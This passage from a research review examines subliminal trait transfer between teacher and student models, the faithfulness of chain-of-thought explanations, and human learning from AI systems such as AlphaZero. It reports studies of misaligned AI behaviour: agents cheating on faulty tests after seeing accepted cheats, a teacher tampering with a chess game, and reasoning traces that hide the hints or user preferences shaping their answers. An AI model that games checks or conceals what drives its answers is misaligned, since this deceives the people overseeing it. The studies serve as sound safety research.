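When a teacher and a student share a base model, some of the student's task gain may come from imitating the teacher's general behaviour rather than from the content of its explanations. To rule this out, researchers would need to test the same explanations on a student with a different base model.

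Dubiński and colleagues also transferred a conditional rule. The teacher answered in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on its number lists answered in French 23.5% of the time when the prompt contained a woman's name, and never when it contained a man's name or no name. In another experiment, the teacher tended strongly to cheat at a computer chess game by tampering with it. Its students, also trained only on numbers, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

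In these two experiments, the students matched the teacher's probabilities. A student that saw only the text needed 50 times as much data to learn the French rule, and learned it less strongly. In a test of a harder skill, predicting the outputs of a random mathematical function, a student that saw only the text learned nothing but the answer format.

A teacher can pass on a different trait from its own. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers a favourite colour, city or animal and measured how much more probable each possible favourite became for the student. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of "green" more than its probability of "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, another answer, often a closely related one, gained more than the teacher's own favourite. The pattern also appeared when students were trained on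 solutions to GSM8K problems. A developer who tests a student only for the teacher's exact trait could therefore miss a related one.

### The LoRA dispute

Some researchers doubt that the effect is a general feature of training. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small added set. For each table of weights W, LoRA learns two narrow tables, B and A, and the model then uses

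> W + (α/r) · BA

where α is a scaling factor. The rank r is the width of the narrow tables. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 8 adjusts only 16,000.

Nief and colleagues fine-tuned open models on 10,000 number lists at different ranks. The preference passed most strongly at medium ranks, and weakly or not at all at very low and very high ones. With full fine-tuning, it didn't pass at all. Transfer also depended on the prompt. A student trained with Qwen's standard opening instructions named the wolf in up to 50.4% of its answers when the same instructions were present, but in about 13% without them. The researchers conclude that the effect is a fragile by-product of particular settings.

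Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) answer most of this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for all ranks, which sets the size of each training step. When Feng and colleagues chose the best rate for each rank separately, the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly, and the peak at medium ranks disappeared.

They also found that full fine-tuning needs more data than LoRA. With 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student trained with rank-1 LoRA named the cat 87% of the time, and a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small set of lists many times was much less effective than adding new ones. Subliminal learning therefore doesn't require LoRA, although Nief and colleagues were right that full fine-tuning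 doesn't produce it with the amount of data they used.

Feng and colleagues suggest that the effect is strong whenever training favours simple changes to the model. A student with many adjustable weights and few lists can memorise the lists one by one. With fewer weights or more lists, it is easier to learn a single change that accounts for all the lists, and adopting the teacher's preference may be such a change. In support of this, they found that adding a penalty to keep the trained weights small raised the preference for cats in a student with a rank of 128 from 0% to 78%, using the same 10,000 lists.

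Two doubts remain about how often this would happen in practice. Feng and colleagues tested their students with the same standard instructions used in training, so their results don't address the finding that the effect depends on the prompt. They also picked the learning rates that transferred the preference most strongly. When they picked the rates at which students best predicted new lists from the teacher, as a developer might, preferences for owls and dogs hardly passed at any rank, though preferences for cats and dolphins still did.

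### What carries the trait

Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* (2025) offered an early explanation, that some tokens are entangled. A model has to represent a great many tokens in a limited space, so raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of certain numbers. Schrodi and colleagues later found that preferences still passed when the training data contained no entangled tokens. They traced the signal to the few positions where teachers with different favourites would write different numbers.

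Neither finding explains how the student turns these numbers into a preference. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose an answer. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that, when added to a model's internal activity, pushes its behaviour in a certain direction. They calculated one for each teacher:

> v = average of (activity with the instructions to love cats − activity with neutral instructions)

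Training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's internal activity in nearly the same direction. When the researchers removed v from the teacher's activity while it wrote, its numbers transferred almost none of the preference. Adding v to a teacher with no instructions about cats made its numbers transfer the preference. Undoing the shift in the trained student removed more than half of its acquired preference.

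This account also explains why the base model matters. Adding a steering vector makes a model more likely to talk about cats, but it also changes unrelated text in ways specific to that model. A filter removes the mentions of cats but leaves these side effects. A student with the same base model can reproduce them by learning the vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. In a different model, the same side effects aren't connected to cats in this way.

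The account is incomplete, as Blank and colleagues acknowledge. They found that when an animal's vector didn't change the model's favourite, as with rabbits and frogs, the preference for that animal didn't transfer either. But Feng and colleagues transferred preferences for both, using the same Qwen model with a lower rank and a suitable learning rate. The account also has difficulty with skills. The best steering vector Dubiński and colleagues found for counting letters reached 48.8%, below their best student's 59.8%. On words that contained the letter more times than any word in the teacher's training, the vector produced no correct answers, while the student got 11.1% right. A single vector probably explains simple preferences well, but not everything a teacher can pass to a student.

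### Between model families

Transfer between different base models is possible but weak when the data consists of numbers. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Llama model on the same million lists from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. In an experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, skill at counting letters didn't pass from Qwen to Nemotron, a model from another family. The Nemotron student scored 9.5%, about the same as its control, although it reached 80.9% when trained on the task directly.

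Natural language seems to transfer more. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report that preferences can pass between different models through ordinary text, even after extensive filtering, perhaps because the text still contains faint clues to its writer's preference. Feng and colleagues examined data from this study written by a teacher that favoured Catholicism, and found that about 1 example in 200 contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". When they used a stricter model to filter newly generated data of this kind, students named Catholicism about half as often. That comparison rests on a single training run, but it suggests that part of the signal was in the meaning of the words, which a different model can also learn from.

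The danger of training students on explanations therefore depends on whether the teacher and student share a base model. R1 had a different base model from its six Qwen and Llama students, so hidden signals like those in the number experiments were probably weak. The danger is greater when a company trains a new version of a model on an earlier version's traces, a practice Cloud and colleagues describe as routine. They recommend tracking which models produced the training data, as well as testing the finished model's behavior.

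### Copying a visible example

Models can also pick up bad habits from text in their prompt, without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming tasks with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. The agents could read a record of their teammates' work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Having an AI reviewer reject nearly every cheat helped, but 34% of the agents that saw one in the record still cheated. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, instead reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

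This process differs from subliminal learning. The agent sees a cheat that works and, if it is marked as accepted, may infer that the method is allowed. A person or a filter can find the cheat by reading the record. Readers can't see the signal in the number lists, but it had no effect on a model that only read them. A visible example can influence any model that reads it, though the effect may not last once the text is gone. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%.

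## Does an explanation that teaches well show how the teacher works?

An explanation can teach a student well without showing how the teacher reached its answer. In two recent studies, most of the information that explanations conveyed could have come from a different model. A smaller part seems to be specific to the teacher, so good teaching is weak evidence about how a model works.

Interpretability research aims to find out what a model computes. Some researchers trace which parts of the network produce an answer. Reading the model's own explanation is much easier, but a convincing explanation may not be faithful. Hase and colleagues criticise the older practice of scoring explanations by how closely they resemble human ones. If the correct answer is A and the teacher picks B, an explanation that argues for A will score well, although it can't explain why the teacher picked B.

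Anyone who knows how a model decides should be able to predict what it will do on new questions, so many researchers measure simulation gain, which is how much an explanation improves those predictions.

### Ranking methods by what students learn

Pruthi and colleagues used simulation gain to compare seven standard methods of explaining a model's answers. Each method marks the words that supposedly mattered most, and the methods disagree a good deal. When each picked the top 10% of words in a set of film reviews, any two methods shared between 11% and 49% of their choices, compared with 10% for random picks.

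The teacher was a BERT model, a small language model trained to judge whether a review was positive, and it was right 93.5% of the time. Students trained on its answers, with or without the marked words, and then predicted its answers on new reviews without marks. In the version below, training also pushed the student's attention weights toward the marked words.

| Words marked during training | Matches with the teacher (1,000 reviews) | Matches with the teacher (2,000 reviews) |
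|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 92.6% |
| Random words | 90.6% | 92.4% |
| Words whose position encodes the verdict | 82.8% | 88.3% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 92.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 93.6% |
| The teacher's attention weights | 93.9% | 95.2% |

LIME makes many small changes to the text, records how the teacher's answer changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. Integrated gradients measure how sensitive the answer is to each word as the input changes gradually from empty to the real text. The third row checks for leakage. Its marks would allow perfect predictions if the student could see them in the test, but training on them hurt the student's performance.

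Attention weights could have ranked first only because the students learned through their own attention. But they also helped an older kind of network that has no attention mechanism and learned to predict the marks as a separate task. With 4,000 reviews, the rate at which it matched the teacher rose from 71.1% to 78.1%.

Explanations helped most when the student had seen few of the teacher's answers. On a question-answering task, they raised the student's score by 7.9 points with 250 examples but did not raise it with 16,000. With enough examples, a student can apparently work out the teacher's behaviour without explanations.

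Pruthi and colleagues also tried the test on people. Thirty crowdworkers saw 40 reviews with marked words and then predicted the teacher's verdicts on 20 new ones. They were right 69.0% of the time when attention weights chose the marked words, 68.0% when LIME chose them and 75.0% when they were chosen at random. With so few people, these differences could easily be chance, and the experiment provides no evidence that the marks that helped models also helped people.

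### When the explanation gives the answer away

If the student can read the explanation during the test, the explanation can again leak the answer. The leakage-adjusted score of Hase and colleagues gives equal weight to explanations that leak the answer and those that don't, so in this case it can differ sharply from the overall gain.

Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak the answer, and that the student predicts 60% of the teacher's answers without help. It predicts 100% with the leaking explanations, a gain of 40 points, and 50% with the other ten, a loss of 10. The overall gain is 35 points, even though the student did worse with the only explanations that required any understanding. The adjusted score is 15, the average of 40 and −10.

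The contrast is even sharper in their real results, where a student given one teacher's explanations of the e-SNLI questions correctly predicted 93.7% of the teacher's answers, yet the adjusted score was −15.8. The explanations that didn't leak the answer tended to mislead the student. Human explanations scored 4.3 on the same task and 14.7 on commonsense questions, and the best model came close to both scores.

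People's ratings of the explanations had no clear relationship with the adjusted score. The best predictor of a high rating was whether a model could guess the answer from the explanation alone.

Pruthi and colleagues point out a weakness in the adjustment. If all the explanations leak, there is no second group, so the score is undefined. If all but one leak, the one that doesn't determines half the score.

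### Predicting the next answer

A harder test is whether an explanation of one answer helps a student predict the teacher's answer to a different question. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, built 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about the same Wikipedia passage. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters acted as teachers. The student, GPT-5-mini, saw the first question and the teacher's answer, then predicted the teacher's answer to the second question, once with an explanation of the first answer and once without. The table shows the simulation gain from the explanation in percentage points, counting only exact matches.

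| Explanation of the first answer | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace, written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence of the passage | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential text, reworded by a model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

A program chose the influential sentences and words by changing parts of the passage and measuring the effect on the teacher's answer. For Llama, a random sentence gave a gain of only 4.5 points, so the choice of sentence mattered.

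It is less clear that the student learned how the teacher works. Hong and Roth's published prompts do not include the passage, so an explanation could help just by telling the student what the passage contains. In one of their examples, the second question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the student guessed 1890. After seeing in the teacher's trace that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, the student correctly predicted that the teacher would decline to answer. Information about the passage can't account for all the results, because the explanations written after the answer also drew on the passage and helped far less.

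Hong and Roth's next experiment tests more directly whether the information is about the teacher. They gave the student one model's trace and asked it to predict another model's answers. Llama's traces improved predictions of Qwen's answers by 20.1 points and of Mistral's by 16.3. The average gain across all six pairings was 19.6 points, compared with 21.5 when the trace came from the model being predicted. About nine tenths of the benefit therefore didn't depend on whose trace it was. Hong and Roth conclude that the traces mainly carry information about the task.

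They also ran a version of the test by Pruthi and colleagues. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter student on a teacher's answers, with or without its explanations, and then gave the student the passage and a new question. Training on Llama's traces raised the student's agreement with Llama by 15.3 points, while training on Mistral's raised agreement with Mistral by 3.3. The highlighted sentences, which had looked useful in the prompt, lowered agreement with Llama by 1.0 point and left agreement with Mistral unchanged. In another check, when DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini as the student, the gain from Llama's highlighted sentences fell from 16.9 points to 3.9, while the gain from its traces fell only to 17.9.

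### Do models know something about themselves?

A larger study, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem of the missing passage. It gave 18 teacher models short descriptions of cases, such as a patient who may have heart disease, and asked for a yes-or-no judgement and an explanation. Five other models, the students, then predicted the teacher's judgement of a similar case that differed in one or two details. The students always saw the full description of both cases.

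If a student is already right most of the time, there isn't much left to gain, so the researchers divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

> normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A student that improves from 80% to 86% has gained 6 of a possible 20 points, a normalised gain of 30%. The 18 models' explanations produced normalised gains of 11% to 37%, so the best ones corrected about a third of the students' wrong predictions.

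Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The normalised gains fell only slightly, from 30–36% to 28–33%. The outside model has no access to how the teacher reached its answer, so its explanation can't report that process. The explanation can still describe the process roughly correctly, because models with similar training may weigh the same facts in similar ways.

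The remaining difference of 2 to 4 points is small, but it appeared in all five model families, even where the outside model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But in four of the families, the advantage may come from the teacher's access to its own reasoning trace. The Gemma 3 models, which do not write such traces, had the smallest advantage, at 1.7 points.

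Although the averages were good, between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five students to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the four men died both times. A reader applying its stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight again. Explanations of such moral choices had the lowest normalised gain of the seven subjects, at 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diagnosing diabetes.

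A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so a prediction can fail even when the explanation is good. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single answer is therefore poor evidence about faithfulness. Mayne and colleagues estimate that this randomness limits the normalised gain for Qwen3-32B to 77.8%. Its explanations reached 35.6%, so most of the shortfall from 100% has other causes.

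### Planting a hint

Researchers can also test faithfulness by adding a known influence on a model's answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint almost certainly influenced it, and a faithful trace should mention the hint.

In a 2025 experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training methods and model family predicted the rate better than size did. Three automatic ways of classifying the same traces gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so the exact figures depend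 on the classification method.

A keyword search also found that about 87.5% of the traces acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. A reader who sees only the final answer will often miss a cause that appears in the trace.

Real influences are often less obvious than a professor's note. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models evidence of a user's preferences, such as political views, before asking about a county's vote on resettling refugees. Each model sometimes saw a plain summary of the preference and sometimes had to infer it from raw material such as emails. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a software tool's output, as it might when an agent looks up a user's files.

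The researchers required the model to state in its trace that it was adapting its answer to the preference, not just mention the preference. Among answers that followed the preference, all 15 models did this less often when the evidence came from a tool rather than a message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The difference between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for one OLMo model. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap.

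Ordinary training can make a model's explanations less faithful to how it reaches its answers. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a model that learned arithmetic by reinforcement learning on problems with hints, three quarters of them correct. As training went on, the model followed wrong hints more often but rarely mentioned hints in its traces. The reward depended on the answer, so reporting where the answer came from earned the model nothing extra.

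### What a missing hint means

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, dispute that leaving out the hint makes a trace unfaithful. They argue that the trace may just be incomplete, because a short text can't list everything that affected a large network. They tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and in every setting at least 80% of the traces failed the hint test. They then applied other tests to the failed traces.

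One of these replaces the whole trace with three dots. If the model then changes its answer, the trace must have contributed to the original one. The answer changed for more than 20% of the failed traces in many settings, and for 60% in one. Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can affect the answer through a trace that never mentions it. The hint changes what the model writes, and the changed text leads to a different answer. Such a trace helps produce the answer, even though a reader can't learn from it why the answer changed.

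The models also wrote many traces for each question. With 16 attempts, the chance that at least one trace mentioned the professor rose to almost 90% for a Gemma model, but stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. For less obvious hints, such as a label hidden in the question's formatting, extra attempts made little difference. The Gemma result supports the idea that the omission is partly a matter of selection, but a person who reads only one trace, or a student model that trains on one, may still get a trace that omits the hint.

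The disagreement arises partly because the tests measure different things. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) sorts them by whether they change the text, change the model's weights or examine its internal mechanisms. It warns that training a model to do better on one measure may not improve the others. Faithfulness also depends on the difficulty of the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the written steps to succeed, and that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Even on hard problems, a model can reach a correct answer through invalid steps, as the manatee problems showed.

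*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a trace is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. It describes traces as useful for communication and monitoring, but calls for a separate check before anyone treats a trace as an account of how the model works.

### Teaching and faithfulness can come apart

The problem about Roger's tennis balls shows how an unfaithful explanation can teach. Suppose the prompt includes a note that a professor thinks the answer is 11. The teacher adopts this answer and then writes "2 cans of 3 balls are 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11". A student that reads this can learn to solve similar problems, so the task gain is real. But the teacher didn't use the calculation to get its answer. If the note had said 10, the teacher would have answered 10, while the student would have predicted that the teacher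 would answer 11.

*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes a similar case in a real model. Anthropic's researchers traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases where the model made up a plausible chain of reasoning to support an answer it had been given. They could detect this from the internal computation but not from the text. Developers also produce such explanations on purpose when they train a teacher to write the steps to a solution it already has.

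A simulation test would catch the teacher in the invented example only if some of the test questions came with wrong notes. In general, the test can reveal a difference between the stated method and the real one only on questions where the two give different answers. Some pairs of methods always give the same answers. For example, one teacher might work out 17 × 6 as 10 × 6 + 7 × 6, and another as 20 × 6 − 3 × 6. If neither makes mistakes, an explanation of either method lets a student predict both teachers perfectly, so even a perfect score would not show which method a teacher used.

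An explanation can also score well on measures of what matters to the teacher and still teach poorly. Pruthi and colleagues compared their ranking with two common measures of this kind, which test how much the teacher's output changes when it sees only the marked words and when those words are removed. LIME came first on both, yet students trained on its marks often did no better than students without any. Attention weights came second or third and taught the students best. Both measures favour LIME, however, because it works by testing the teacher on altered text.

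Pruthi and colleagues note that, at the extreme, a full list of the teacher's weights could count as a complete explanation. A student with the same architecture could copy the weights and match the teacher every time, but a person would learn almost nothing from billions of numbers. Pruthi and colleagues therefore limit explanations to forms people can understand and test them on students built differently from the teacher. How well an explanation teaches depends on the student as well as on the explanation's accuracy.

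### The case for prediction as a test

Mayne and colleagues would accept that prediction can't identify every detail of a computation. They argue that people mostly want explanations so they can know how a model will behave in similar cases. A doctor who learns that a model's diagnosis depends heavily on age can use that knowledge without knowing which parts of the network compute it. Prediction tests directly measure whether an explanation gives people this kind of knowledge. Hint tests depend on models falling for the hint, and newer models do so less often, which leaves less to measure. A prediction test stays informative as long as researchers can find cases on which the model's answers vary.

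Researchers can also train the teacher to pass this test. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) add a hint to a question, then have a student read the teacher's trace and predict what the teacher would answer without the hint. If the trace leads the student to the wrong prediction, the teacher rewrites the trace to state the hint's influence and trains on the new version. The teacher may still follow the hint, as long as its trace makes this clear.

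This training raised the student's score by 35 points for gpt-oss-120b. The score rewards detecting a hint's influence and penalises false alarms, so a teacher couldn't score well by always claiming that a hint had influenced it. But on general questions without planted hints, the improvement was only 2 points, and the training didn't carry over to hints that argue against an answer instead of for one. The teacher became much better at reporting one kind of influence, which is useful for monitoring, but it didn't gain a general ability to explain itself.

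*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models should actively teach people how they work. In "agentic interpretability", a model explains itself over a long conversation. It keeps track of what the person knows and misunderstands, and offers explanations without waiting for the right question, which helps the person understand the model better. A model might explain, for example, that it rates flowery language highly, and the person would then try to predict how it rates new texts. Kim and colleagues measure understanding through this kind of prediction. They hope the approach could eventually teach people concepts that only machines have, including in chess.

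A conversation has advantages over a fixed explanation. The crowdworkers in the study by Pruthi and colleagues saw a fixed set of reviews and couldn't test their guesses. A person who can ask "what would you do if the patient were older?" can look for cases where a stated rule fails, as the rule in GPT-5.2's moral choice did. Kim and colleagues support their proposal with hypothetical examples, though, and concede that models do not know why they behave as they do. They also warn that a model's representation of its user may change its behaviour in unwanted ways. This is a practical concern, since the models studied by Gema and colleagues often adapted their answers to a user's preferences without saying so.

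For models that may be deceptive, Kim and colleagues recommend methods that inspect the network directly. They also suggest combining inspection with the model's own explanations, which they call "open-model surgery". Researchers would switch off or strengthen parts of the network while the model explains what is changing, then compare its account with what they observe. This would test explanations against the computation, even in cases like the two ways of multiplying 17 by 6, where both methods give the same answer.

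## Can people learn from AI systems in the same way?

People can learn from AI systems and keep what they learn, but there is less evidence for this than for AI models learning from other models. In the most ambitious attempt to teach people knowledge found only in a machine, four chess grandmasters improved after studying an AI program's moves. Most other experiments use ordinary school or professional material. In several of them, people did better while they had an AI system's help, but no better or even worse than others once the help was removed.

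### Finding an idea inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing against itself, and it plays far better than any person. It doesn't write explanations, so Schut, Tomašev and colleagues had to identify the chess concepts it had learned before they could teach them to people (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025; preprint 2023).

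They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a direction in the network's internal activity, much as Blank and colleagues did with a preference for cats. Before AlphaZero moves, it searches through possible continuations and settles on one. The researchers compare this chosen line of play with a line it rejected. If z⁺ₜ is the activity of one layer of the network at step t of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is the activity at the same step of the rejected line, they look for a direction v such that

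> v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Suppose the layer had only two neurons (the numbers are invented). The chosen line produces activities of (5, 1) and then (7, 1), and the rejected line produces (4, 3) and then (3, 0). A direction that counts only the first neuron passes, because 5 is more than 4 and 7 is more than 3. A direction that counts only the second neuron fails at the first step, where 1 is less than 3.

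The real layers have thousands of neurons, so many directions would satisfy the inequality. The program picks one that relies on few neurons, and it compares the chosen line of play with several rejected ones to rule out accidental matches. The inequality is reversed when a plan is meant to prevent something, such as losing a piece.

Schut and colleagues wanted to concentrate on advanced ideas, so they used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, which means it should score about 61% against the other.

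One of the resulting concepts involves manoeuvres across the whole board. In one example, White's queen and rook are close to a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with the rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen and regroups on the other side of the board. This gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

### A machine student as the filter

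Many of the directions found in this way apply to a single position or represent something players already know. The researchers filtered them mainly by trying to teach each concept to another network.

For each direction, a program collected positions in which it favoured AlphaZero's chosen line. The student was the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero whose first choice matched the final version's in fewer than 20% of these positions. It trained on some of them to match the final version's move probabilities, using forward KL divergence as the loss. The researchers then measured how often the student and the final version agreed on other positions for the same concept.

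Any examples from a much stronger teacher might help a student, so for comparison, other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and they improved much less. In the cases the paper shows, 50 passes through a small set of examples improved the student as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of its original self-play training. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activity on positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games, and found the main directions in each set. They then tried to rebuild each concept from k of these directions:

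> novelty = error when rebuilding v from human games − error when rebuilding v from AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

A positive score means that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games. It doesn't show that the concept is unknown to people, since grandmasters may understand a plan that they rarely play. The researchers acknowledge that any description of a new concept will resemble known ideas, and suggest that the novelty may lie in how AlphaZero combines those ideas and when it applies them.

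### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles took part in the study. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. They first solved puzzles without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last phases at random.

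| Grandmaster | Puzzles solved before | Puzzles solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four grandmasters improved. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 afterwards. In one puzzle, a grandmaster placed a bishop on a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero instead attacks with the bishop first, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn move weakens Black's king enough for White to give up the queen a few moves later and still come out ahead. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

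The grandmasters learned from examples, without a written explanation or a name for any concept. Schut and colleagues chose this method partly to avoid the ways a generated description can go wrong. The result therefore shows something about teaching by demonstration but very little about the explanations that language models write.

The paper doesn't describe a control group for the grandmasters. The machine students were compared with networks trained on random positions, but no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions or took the final test without a lesson. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but consider it less likely for players of this standard, who look for such moves anyway. Because each grandmaster studied different concepts, the researchers could have checked this by adding some puzzles for concepts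 that the player had not studied.

The study was also small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The paper gives an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But if each concept counts once, those rises and falls imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the average is less certain than the paper's figure suggests. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say a larger one is necessary. The study had no later test, so it doesn't show whether the grandmasters kept what they had learned.

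### Go players after AlphaGo

The board game Go provides evidence on a much larger scale and over several years. AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with moves that surprised experts. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, compared 749,190 moves by professional players with the moves a strong AI program would have chosen. After a program of this kind became publicly available, the players made fewer and smaller mistakes, and their moves matched the AI program's more often. Young players improved more than older ones.

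According to the review *Computers and chess masters*, the quality of play was fairly stable until 2017. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Players choose their moves alone in official games, so apart from cases of cheating, they improved without help. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) describes a similar measure that detected a real case of cheating.

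Better play after 2017 could have had other causes, but the review cites a natural experiment by Shin and colleagues that addresses this. South Korean men must do military service, and players in the army had no access to the new programs. They did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. The soldiers may also have had less time to practise, but this comparison is still better evidence than anything in the grandmaster study.

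It is less clear what the players learned. The improvement was largest early in the game. Choi and colleagues point out that uncertainty is highest there, but openings are also the easiest part of the game to memorise. Copying a program's opening moves would raise a player's score even if the player didn't understand why they work. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that human moves have matched those of an AlphaGo-like program much more often since 2017, but leaves open whether people are copying AI solutions and passing them on.

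The timing suggests that access to a Go program helped players more than seeing a few brilliant games. Karlsson, a blogger, points out that human play improved about 18 months after AlphaGo's victory, when the free program Leela Zero appeared. Players could then use tools that showed the program's analysis of any position. Schut and colleagues suggest a similar approach for chess, in which a grandmaster could play a different move and see how AlphaZero responds.

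### Better with help, or better afterwards

A person using a chatbot is in much the same situation as a student model with an explanation in its prompt. A high score shows that the help was useful, but the person may not be able to do the task alone. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports that people who had used an AI assistant on a business problem did somewhat better on follow-up questions answered without it. The paper calls this "carry over" rather than learning, because the questions came immediately afterwards and concerned the same problem. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) proposes a much stricter standard, which is whether people can judge new claims on new topics months later, without the assistant.

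Few experiments come close to that standard, and their results conflict. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several. In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, access to an assistant raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations on a supervised test taken without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. (If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size moves an average student to about the 61st percentile.) But when Barcaui gave 120 people a surprise test after 45 days, those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally. Shen and Tamkin found that software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz and hadn't saved a significant amount of time.

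How people used the assistant may explain some of the disagreement. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the gains were concentrated among people who asked for explanations of concepts. Those who asked it to write text for them lost their gains once they could no longer use it. Shen and Tamkin saw a similar pattern in screen recordings. In both studies, people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been keener to learn.

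Experiments that vary the assistant avoid this problem. *Verification Learning Theory* describes one that Bastani and colleagues ran with high-school mathematics students. Students who practised with an unrestricted chatbot did worse on a later exam than those who practised without one, while a version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. The unrestricted chatbot's effect is the human counterpart of answer leakage, since a person can copy a stated answer as easily as a model can.

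Performance during practice can therefore be misleading:

- In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles, and their scores with AI help consistently overestimated how well they did afterwards on their own. People with cheap access to help also seemed to improve less than people with none, although the evidence for this was weak.
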